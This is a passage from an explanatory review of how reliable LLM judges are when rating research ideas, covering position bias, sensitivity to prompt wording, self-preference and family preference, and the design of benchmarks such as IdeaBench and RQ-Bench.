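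Evaluators can look for circles in their results. *CurmElo*, a method for building rankings from forced choices, counts how many breaks in transitivity each item takes part in. This check works only if all three ideas in a possible circle have been compared with each other, so it is least useful when few of the possible pairs are compared, which is also when it is most needed. Judging each quality separately should also help, because it gives the judge fewer chances to change its criterion between pairs.

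### Pairs or lists

Listwise ranking avoids circular preferences within a list and takes fewer prompts than pairwise comparison. Covering the 1,225 pairs among 50 ideas would take at least 205 lists of four. However, the longer prompts may make the judge less accurate.

*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests judges in all three formats, using ideas from papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences in 2025. The answer key is the conference's decision on each paper, which was, from worst to best, rejection, poster, spotlight or talk. Easy pairs match a rejected paper with a spotlight or talk, and hard pairs match papers with neighbouring outcomes. Each list contains four similar papers, one with each outcome. The InnoEval system searches for related papers, web pages and code, then has five simulated reviewers with different backgrounds assess each idea. It ranks a list by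 comparing the resulting reports. The table also shows the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a plain prompt to reason step by step.

| Task | Guessing | Plain prompt | InnoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea: accepted or rejected | 50% | 40.6% | 75.6% |
| Easy pair: which did better | 50% | 46.5% | 80.8% |
| Hard pair: which did better | 50% | 40.5% | 63.0% |
| List: find the best | 25% | 36.6% | 65.1% |
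| List: give the exact order | 4.2% | 7.0% | 22.1% |

The plain prompt did worse than guessing on pairs and somewhat better than guessing on lists. Asking a model to choose between two ideas therefore does not guarantee a good judgment, despite the encouraging result on the 2024 conference papers.

InnoEval scored 22.1% on exact orders and 63.0% on hard pairs, but an exact order is a much stricter test. To put four ideas in the right order, a judge must get all three neighbouring pairs right. If it had a 63% chance on each and its mistakes were independent, it would succeed 25% of the time. The list format therefore seems to have reduced InnoEval's accuracy only slightly. This may not apply to IdeaBench, where GPT-4o ranks four paragraphs without any reports. When Qiao and colleagues limited InnoEval's search to academic papers, its accuracy fell more on pairs and lists than on single ideas,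 so comparisons may need more background knowledge than individual assessments.

The better format also depends on whether more ideas will be added later. Ranking a list works well for a fixed set, such as one published idea and three generated ones. Pairwise contests are more practical for a growing pool such as Co-Scientist's, because a new hypothesis can get a rating from a few contests without the judge ranking all the others again.

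## Verdicts that change with order and wording

LLM judges often change their verdict when somebody swaps the order of the ideas or rephrases the question, but a judge that responds only to the ideas should not. Researchers can check for this without knowing which idea is better, so it is one of the easiest tests of a judge.

### Swapping the order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and checking whether it picks the same idea both times. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test on chatbot answers, found that most LLM judges favoured the first position.

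Some contradictions are due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested 12 judges on three measures. Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when nothing changes, position consistency is how often it keeps its verdict when the answers swap positions, and preference fairness is how evenly its inconsistent verdicts are split between the positions.

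Presentation order still affects verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1), compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

Another measure is how far the first item's win rate is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), this gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Frontier and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps. But a judge with a small gap can still be inconsistent, because it may favour the first item on some questions and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred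 the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, yet 24 of the 29 showed a significant position effect when tested individually.

The direction of the bias is also hard to predict from one task to another, so a judge of research ideas has to be tested on research ideas. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the same 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the order affected 329 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and in 273 of those it chose the second summary both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 cases. However, in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between baby names and picked the first one 82% of the time.

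### How position bias can reverse a result

Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer the generated idea to the published one in 60% of pairs. The actual judge picks whichever idea comes first in a random 20% of pairs and agrees with the unbiased judge in the rest. If the published idea always comes first, generated ideas can win only in the other 80% of pairs. Their win rate is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which makes the published ideas seem better.

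Let *w* be the win rate the generated ideas would have with an unbiased judge, and let *b* be the share of pairs in which the actual judge picks the first idea regardless of merit.

| Order | Observed win rate | With *w* = 60% and *b* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Published idea always first | (1 − *b*)*w* | 48% |
| Generated idea always first | (1 − *b*)*w* + *b* | 68% |
| Each idea first half the time | (1 − *b*)*w* + *b*/2 | 58% |

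If the true win rate is 60%, putting the published idea first reverses the conclusion whenever *b* is more than one-sixth. Balancing the order still gives a measured rate below 60%, but it is always above 50%.

An evaluator who knows *b* can correct the remaining error, since (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 is 0.60. In this simple model, *b* is also the share of verdicts that reverse after a swap, so the evaluator can measure it by running both orders. However, this can overcorrect, because some reversals are random and order may matter mainly when two ideas are almost equally good. A fair judge would also split its votes about evenly on those pairs, so the balanced result would already be right.

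Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the 48% would stay the same even with a million pairs. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, where the judges tended to favour the second answer. The model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b mostly appeared first. The two models' ratings therefore depended partly on the order in which their answers were shown, and the study had to estimate the bias and remove it.

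### The order of ideas in IdeaBench

Guo and colleagues' printed ranking template puts the target idea first, as Hypothesis 1. GPT-4o's printed explanations use letters instead of numbers, so the actual prompt must have differed slightly from the printed one. The target idea is Hypothesis A in all ten novelty examples and in the first feasibility example. If the four letters had been assigned at random, the chance of the target idea being A in all eleven would be about one in four million.

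A judge that doesn't know which idea is the published one can still favor an idea because of its place in the list. Guo and colleagues argue that their ranking is fair because the judge lacks this knowledge, but their method section does not mention shuffling. The target idea probably came first every time. The labels alone do not prove this, because a program could keep the letters fixed and still list the ideas in a different order. The ranking script would show the order used.

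If the target did always come first, the effect on the scores depends on whether GPT-4o favors ideas listed earlier or later. Suppose that in 20% of lists GPT-4o ranked the first-listed idea highest regardless of merit. Every Insight Score, the share of generated ideas that rank above the target, would then be 80% of what it should be. After correction, three of the four novelty scores below 0.5 in the main results would rise above 0.5, although one would reach only 0.501.

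Suppose instead that GPT-4o put the first idea at the bottom in 20% of the novelty lists. Three of the ten novelty scores above 0.5 would fall below it. GPT-4o's own score would fall from 0.766 to 0.71, still above the published ideas. The low feasibility scores are also fairly robust, because even a 20% bias towards the first idea would raise the highest of them only from 0.305 to 0.38. In each case, the order of the models would stay the same if the bias were equally strong for all of them.

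Position bias may be especially strong in long lists. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of getting a ranking from a judge. Position bias was greatest when the judge wrote the whole ranking directly, as in IdeaBench, and smallest when it worked through pairwise preferences first. The simplest precaution is to shuffle the four ideas separately for each of the 2,374 papers, which would put the target in each position about 590 times without any additional calls to the judge.

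### One sentence about reviewers

Wording can matter more than order. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, from October 2026, Sternlicht and colleagues tested this with ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 find passages in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages.

Sternlicht and colleagues counted an idea as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. For the less novel ideas, they reversed all these conditions. This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas, each presented as an abstract with the experimental results removed.

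They then made two sets of 154 pairs. The human-only set pairs each novel idea with a less novel human idea from the same research area. The mixed set pairs it with an idea by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. Six judges chose the more novel idea in each pair. They also decided, one idea at a time, whether each was novel enough for a leading conference.

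Each judge gave six answers per pair, three with the ideas in each order, and the idea with more votes won. A three-to-three tie counted as a failure. The standard prompt defined novelty in detail and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one part of this setup at a time.

Two of the alternative prompts were adapted from the short one that Si and colleagues used for their tournament. One stated that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked the judge to identify the idea "judged as novel". The other left out this statement and asked only which idea "is novel". The table shows how often each judge picked the more novel idea.

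| Judge | Human-only pairs, standard prompt | Mixed pairs, standard prompt | Mixed pairs, short prompt with reviewers | Mixed pairs, short prompt without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 86.4% | 100% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% |
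| GPT-5.4 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the mixed pairs by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of them. On human-only pairs, the same edit lowered accuracy by about 7 points for GPT-5.4 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tested both judges only on human ideas would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was steadier, which was far from true on the mixed pairs.

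The sentence about reviewers was false for the mixed pairs, since no reviewer had seen the generated ideas, but it still helped every judge. Perhaps it turned the task into recognising which abstract came from a real paper, which may be easier than judging novelty. To test whether writing style was responsible, Sternlicht and colleagues converted every idea into the same two-part plan, with a purpose and a mechanism. The effects remained, so prose style alone cannot explain them, although the content of an idea may also reveal that a machine wrote it. In this format, GPT-5.4 was no longer steady on human ideas, and the short prompt without reviewers left it 24 points below its standard result.

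When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the warning about haphazard combinations and two other cautions, all six judges did about 6 to 21 points worse on the mixed pairs, while results on human-only pairs mostly changed little. The researchers suggest that generated ideas rely more on such combinations than human ideas do. The IdeaBench prompt has no such warning, which strengthens the suspicion that GPT-4o rewarded combinations there.

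### Comparing two idea generators

Developers often want to know which of two systems produces more novel ideas. To simulate this comparison, Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ideas by GPT-5.4 with ideas by GPT-5.1. Nobody knew which ideas were more novel, so they measured only how many verdicts changed with the prompt. On average, a new prompt changed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts, though the share ranged from 13% to 56.5% for individual judges.

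Changing the prompt sometimes had a large effect on win rates. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.5 won 38.3% of contests under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the short prompt that mentioned reviewers. Ties did not count as wins, which may explain part of the difference. The GPT judges changed 13% to 25% of their verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and no win rate moved by more than 7.1 points.

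A benchmark reports averages, so even many changed verdicts can have little effect on its results if the changes cancel out. But when a system keeps the winner of each comparison and discards the loser, a different prompt would leave it with different ideas.

### What the ties reveal

The judges in this study could not declare a tie, so a tie arose only when a judge's six votes split evenly. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on 12.3% of human-only pairs and 35.1% of mixed pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 tied on 4.5% and 18.2%. The other four judges tied on no more than about 7% of either set. Switching from the standard prompt to the short prompt that left out the reviewers raised Claude Opus 4.6's tie rate on human-only pairs from 0.6% to 35.7%.

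Ties also push the chance level for the table above below 50%. A judge that tossed a coin for each of its six votes would tie on 31% of pairs and pick the right idea in only 34%. Counting each tie as half a success returns the chance level to 50%. On mixed pairs, this raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 39.6% to 57.1% and GPT-5.4's from 40.9% to 45.8%. With a sample of 154 pairs, GPT-5.4's adjusted score is too close to 50% to show that it did worse than chance.

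Sternlicht and colleagues also ran the test with only one vote in each order. A tie then means the judge chose the same position twice, so the tie rate also measures how often swapping two research ideas reverses the verdict. On mixed pairs, the tie rate was 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 6.5% and 14.9% for the other four models. On human-only pairs, it was 27.3% and 12.3% for the two weaker Claude models and at most 11.7% for the rest. Current judges can therefore be fairly consistent about order and still very sensitive to wording, as GPT-5.4 was.

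### Retrieval, reasoning and purpose-built judges

Sternlicht and colleagues gave novelty judges the abstracts of five related papers for each idea. This raised accuracy on mixed pairs by up to 16 points for the two weaker Claude models, but it did little for the other judges and slightly lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy.

They looked closely at ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had judged an idea correctly until it saw the papers. In five, it made the mistake described earlier and called a poor idea novel. In the other five, it judged a good idea to be old after reading the papers. One of these was a human idea that combined two mathematical tools for comparing distributions. Reviewers had praised the combination, and GPT-5.4 at first called it "a genuinely new synthesis". After reading separate papers on each tool, GPT-5.4 dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

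Better search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, judged one idea at a time and could search the web without limit before each verdict. Its macro-F1, the average of its *F*₁ scores for novel and non-novel ideas, was 0.78. This was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. The test put searching at some disadvantage, however. To keep the judge from finding the submitted papers, Sternlicht and colleagues excluded everything from the six months or so before the deadline, when many of the closest competing papers would have appeared.

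More reasoning didn't help much either. Judges with adjustable reasoning effort normally ran on the high setting, and switching them to low reduced their performance by at most 7 points. When judging single ideas, GPT-5.4 did about 6 points better on the low setting.

Two systems built to check novelty did worse than plain prompts. On the set with generated ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 with a plain prompt and low reasoning effort had a macro-F1 of 0.854 and cost $2.59 for the whole set. The same model scored 0.772 inside the AI Scientist judge, which cost $82.05, and 0.642 inside Idea Novelty Checker, which cost $30.66. Both systems search the literature before deciding, so they may have the same problems as the judges that received abstracts.

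### The assumption about generated ideas

The accuracy figures for mixed pairs depend on the assumption that every generated idea is less novel than the human idea it is paired with. Sternlicht and colleagues chose the ideas to make this likely, but nobody had checked all 154 pairs. The human ideas came from highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer disputed, while the generated ideas came from an older model that was given no literature and only one attempt.

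A computer science professor judged 30 pairs, each with one human and one generated idea, without knowing the source of either. The pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard. In 25 of them, Claude Opus 4.6 had picked the generated idea or failed to pick a winner, and GPT-5.4 had written the generated idea in four of those 25. Claude Opus 4.6 had judged the other five correctly. The professor spent about five hours on the task, chose the human idea in all 30 pairs, and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

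This is encouraging, since label errors should be most common where a strong judge disagrees with the labels. But it is one person's opinion, and the professor used the same instructions as the judges, including the warning about combinations. Someone who values such combinations more highly might disagree with both the professor and the labels. Four pairs are also too few to show that the assumption holds for stronger generators.

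The finding that judges are unstable does not depend on the study's labels being correct. If a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at least one is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 86 of the 154 pairs under the two short prompts, so at least 86 of its 308 verdicts (about 28%) were wrong.

Both verdicts could be correct, because the two prompts arguably ask different questions. An idea that reviewers judged novel might not really be novel. Sternlicht and colleagues accept that their prompts are not equivalent, but point out that a developer could reasonably choose any of them for the same purpose. Developers who report that one system's ideas are "more novel" rarely add that the result holds only for one wording of the question.

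### Judging one idea at a time

Pointwise judging avoids the problem of order because the judge sees only one idea at a time. It may also be harder to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with chatbot answers and four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordy or flattering, and asked the judges again.

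The rewriting changed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, so position bias cannot explain the difference. They argue that putting two answers side by side draws attention to small differences in tone. Overall, the larger judges did no better than the small ones.

A second experiment used answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, which a program could verify, so the correct verdict was a tie. Answers scored separately received identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed it.

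Separate scores are not necessarily more accurate, though. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict and always recognise a tie, but it could not identify the best answer. The rewriting may also have improved some of the losing answers in the first experiment, where no program could check their quality. The experiments also did not involve research ideas.

For research ideas, changing the judging format does not remove the effect of prompt wording. Sternlicht and colleagues found that pairwise judges were more stable than pointwise ones on human ideas, but not when generated ideas were included. Removing the prompt's warning about combinations raised the macro-F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a pointwise judge, by 12.7 points on the set with generated ideas, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 8.2.

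### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does this after finding that three smaller models contradicted themselves on 25% to 76% of pairs when the order changed. Using both orders keeps position from favoring either side overall, but it leaves a pair undecided when the two verdicts disagree.

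Evaluators can present a list of ideas in several orders. Four ideas have 24 possible orders, but four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) put every idea in every position once. But rotations keep most neighbours together, so B comes straight after A in three of the four lists. Random shuffles are safer if an idea looks better after a weak one.

A judge's consistency rate means little without the number of ties, because a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* separates four outcomes for judges that may answer "equal". Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge chooses the same winner in both orders for 55, answers "equal" in both for 15, reverses its choice for 10, and answers "equal" in only one order for 20. It is consistent in 70 pairs, but in 15 of those it could not decide on a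 winner.

Using several prompts is the most direct protection against wording effects, because it is hard to tell in advance which wording is safe. Blumer and colleagues had an LLM write 50 versions of a simple question about which of two items it preferred, and found that the wording changed which features of the items mattered. Sometimes the reason was fairly clear, as when asking which item the model would "select first" might favour names earlier in the alphabet. More often they found no obvious reason.

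An evaluator should therefore choose the prompts before seeing the results, and report the range as well as the average. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between prompts. If every prompt encourages the judge to reward combinations of familiar methods, averaging won't remove that bias. The evaluator should also test the prompts on machine-written ideas.

Using three prompts and four orders would turn each ranking in IdeaBench into 12, for a total of about 800,000 rankings across the 14 main settings and two qualities. A random sample of 300 papers would need only about 100,000 rankings and would put each model's average score within roughly 0.04 of its value for the full set of papers. For most comparisons, this sample would be a better use of money than ranking all 2,374 papers with a single prompt and a fixed order.

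## Judges that favour machine-written ideas

Shuffling the ideas and averaging over prompts will not correct a judge's preference for machine-written text, because it favours the same ideas in every order and probably under most wordings of the prompt. In IdeaBench, GPT-4o gave its own ideas high marks for novelty, which may reflect such a bias but is not enough to show it.

### Four explanations for one verdict

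GPT-4o might rank one of its own ideas above a researcher's for several reasons. It may show self-preference, which means favouring its own text more than the quality warrants. It may show family preference, which means also favouring text by other OpenAI models. It may favour machine style in general, such as neat phases and exhaustive lists, whichever company's model wrote the text. Or the ranking may be correct because the generated idea is better.

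These explanations predict different results when the author or the judge changes. Self-preference should disappear when another model writes the idea, and family preference should disappear when another developer's model writes it. A general preference for machine style should appear in judges from every developer but be weaker or absent in people. If the idea is better, competent human judges should tend to prefer it too. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from how often one judge prefers machine-written ideas, so they have to vary the author, the judge or both while holding quality constant.

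### Holding quality constant

One way to test whether a judge favours its own answers is to compare it with other judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the win rate a judge gives its own chatbot answers and subtract the win rate a panel of three other models gives them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, and the panel preferred them in 54.5%, so Qwen was, if anything, a little harsh on its own work. A comparison with Llama alone would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of the same pairs.

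The subtraction is less reliable for poor judges. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points above the panel, compared with 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. If the small model's answers deserved to win 8% of their contests, a judge that chose at random would give them 50%, and the subtraction would give a self-preference of 42 points. Much of the apparent bias of small models may therefore come from their inability to judge.

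*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues recorded how often each of 20 models chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

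As judges, eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral, so a judge does not necessarily favour itself. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points towards its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against them.

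The baseline can't completely remove general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it removes these too. When both answers come from other models, either can be the designated one, so a preference for long answers helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still seem to favour itself.

For family preference, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments, and no judge saw its own text. An answer received 1 point if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdicts contradicted each other. The family preference of family *f* is

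*L*(*f*) = *P*(*f*, *f*) − ⅓ Σ *P*(*j*, *f*)

where *P*(*j*, *f*) is the average number of points that judge *j* gives to answers from family *f*, and the sum runs over the three judges from other families. Since all the terms concern the same answers, their quality cancels out. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620, the other judges gave them 0.544 on average, and the difference is 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points.

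After correction for differences in answer quality, judges from all four families favour their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Simply comparing the points a judge gives its own family with those it gives other families would put Qwen's preference at 16.0 points and Yi's at −0.4, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Familiarity may explain part of the preference. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to the words in its own family's answers as to those in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. Still, the result suggests that ranking hypotheses by likelihood, as Rajwal and colleagues did, could favour text by related models even though the ranking model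 is never asked for a verdict.

The formula cannot detect a preference that all the judges share. If every model overrated bullet points by the same amount, the subtraction would remove that bias. Detecting a general preference for machine-written text requires human-written text and, ideally, human judges.

### What a source label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored the selections, including their own, from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

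Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. This doesn't rule out that models prefer their own prose, because the selections contained no prose written by the models.

Telling the judges who had made a selection brought a bias back. Chae and colleagues labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false. Selections with the "own" label scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those with the "other" label, regardless of who had made them. For six of the judges, the "own" label raised scores relative to those they had given without labels, and the "other" label lowered them. For GPT-5.5, only the "other" label had an effect,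 lowering scores, while for Claude Opus 4.7 only the "own" label did, raising them.

They repeated the test with 90 research proposals and Si and colleagues' review form, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten all the proposals in one style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the novelty score by 0.24 points and the overall score by 0.20, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The true source had no significant effect on any score. These shifts are small, but they could change which of two proposals of similar quality ranks higher. They could arise in a system that has a model generate hypotheses and then asks it to rank "your hypotheses".

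Neither label mentioned a person. Marioriyad and colleagues, cited by Chae and colleagues, found that LLM judges ranked expert sources highest, followed by human, LLM and unknown sources. A "human" label might therefore help a researcher's idea even if the judge prefers machine style in unlabelled ideas.

### RQ-Bench

The studies of self-preference and family preference mostly used chatbot answers. RQ-Bench, which Sinhahajari and colleagues published in June 2026, uses research questions and includes human experts. It contains 1,434 questions from 746 computer-science papers dated between January 2025 and April 2026. All the papers had appeared in a journal or at a conference and were in the most-cited tenth of papers in their subfields.

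Language models identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper and the gaps in those works that the paper addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a question connecting those gaps to the paper's contribution, so the reference questions express researchers' ideas in Gemini's words. Human checkers sampled 50 cases and agreed that the paper addressed the question in all of them.

For each reference question, six models read the earlier works, usually only one or two, and each wrote five questions of its own. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged every question from 0 to 3 on originality, how well it addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. A 0 for non-obviousness means the standard next experiment that any reader would propose, and a 3 means a striking angle with no hint in the earlier works. The judges scored each question alone, then scored the reference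 question and one model's five questions in a single prompt.

For each quality, the generated side wins if its highest-scoring question scores higher than the reference. In the combined result, it wins only if both judges score its question higher, and it loses if either judge scores the reference higher. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness.

| Judge | Format | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | Reference wins | GPT-5.5's share without ties |
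|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alone | 44.5% | 48.4% | 7.1% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Together | 79.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Alone | 43.3% | 49.1% | 7.6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Together | 53.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Both combined | Alone | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% | 67% |
| Both combined | Together | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% | 78% |

GPT-5.5's combined win rate also rose from 38.4% to 46.0% on originality and from 53.2% to 63.4% on addressing a gap. Sinhahajari and colleagues call the high scores a "novelty mirage" and conclude that showing the questions together amplifies it.

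The judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, show little sign of favouring their own questions. In the side-by-side format, both gave Gemini's questions a higher win rate on non-obviousness than DeepSeek's, by 5.8 points when Gemini judged and 3.3 when DeepSeek judged. Both ranked GPT-5.5 first. A preference for machine wording also can't explain the wins over the references, because a machine worded the references too.

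### One reference against the best of five

The comparison gives the generated questions five chances to win and the reference question only one. If all six were equally good and no two scored the same, each would be equally likely to come first, and the best of the five generated questions would beat the reference 5/6 of the time, or 83%.

With only four possible scores, many questions tie, which raises the expected figure further. If a generated question and the reference share the top score, the contest is a tie and is excluded from the calculation. If two generated questions share it, the generated side still wins. Suppose one question alone has the top score in half of the cases and two equally good questions share it in the other half. The generated side then wins 75% of contests, loses 8.3% and ties the rest, so it wins 90% of the contests that aren't ties.

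The individual judges gave GPT-5.5 shares of 85% to 91%, about what equal quality would produce. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that either judge rated a typical GPT-5.5 question less obvious than the reference. For Qwen3-30B, they suggest that a typical question was rated more obvious than the reference. When Gemini judged the questions together, the best of Qwen's five won 39.5% of contests and lost 39.6%. Since Qwen needed five attempts to match one reference, its questions are probably worse on average.

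Average scores have the same problem. When Gemini judges only the questions, GPT-5.5's 1.98 for non-obviousness is an average of best-of-five scores, while the reference's 1.41 is an average of single scores. The Insight Score avoids this problem because it counts every generated idea, not only the best.

For a similar reason, most of GPT-5.5's rise from 27.2% to 49.1% could have happened without any growing preference for machine-written questions. Showing the questions together reduced ties by 22.3 points, while the reference's wins hardly changed. If the judges had broken those ties at random among six equal questions, GPT-5.5 would have gained about 18.6 points, compared with the 21.9 it did gain. This comparison is rough, because individual verdicts may have moved in both directions and the two-judge rule complicates the count.

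### What the experts preferred

Sinhahajari and colleagues also had two experts make 50 comparisons between the reference and one GPT-5.5 question. The experts didn't know the source of either and judged only non-obviousness.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
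| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

One pair started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The reference question was how to use tree search, the method such programs use to look ahead, in training language models to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under a particular rule about kings entering enemy territory. Both experts found the reference question less obvious, but both LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's.

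Sinhahajari and colleagues describe GPT-5.5's question in each pair as the "best-of-five" but don't explain how they selected it. They probably used the LLM judges' scores. One question shown to the experts appears elsewhere in the paper as the top-ranked of its five, and for a separate analysis they selected the question with the highest average novelty score.

If the LLM judges did select the questions, their 82% and 52% again include the advantage of five attempts. These figures are close to the 79.3% and 53.3% from the full dataset, which suggests that they come from the same best-of-five scoring. The experts chose between only two options, so equal quality would give an even split.

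A simple estimate of the effect of choosing the best of five questions assumes that quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for the references and the GPT-5.5 questions. Excluding ties, Expert 2 preferred the reference in 60% of pairs. If the reference beats a typical GPT-5.5 question that often, the best of five would beat the reference about 75% of the time. DeepSeek preferred the GPT-5.5 question in 74% of pairs, excluding ties, so it may not have disagreed with Expert 2 at all. Expert 1 preferred the reference in 85% of pairs. On the same assumption, the best of five would win only about 40% of the time. Gemini preferred the GPT-5.5 question in 91% of pairs, well above both estimates.

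The low agreement between experts and LLM judges adds little beyond the difference in their overall preferences. Expert 1 and Gemini agreed on 22% of pairs, against about 19% expected by chance given how often each chose either side. The two experts agreed on 60%, against 49% expected by chance, and the two LLM judges on 52%, against 47%. No two judges agreed strongly about which particular questions were less obvious.

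The experts' preference for the references holds up against these objections, though it is clear for only one expert. A split as uneven as Expert 2's 28 to 19 would occur by chance about one time in four. The preference is stronger evidence that the references are better than GPT-5.5's average question if the selected questions were above that average, and weaker evidence if the LLM judges selected questions that experts particularly dislike. If the experts are right, Gemini's preference for GPT-5.5's questions also seems too strong for selection alone to explain.

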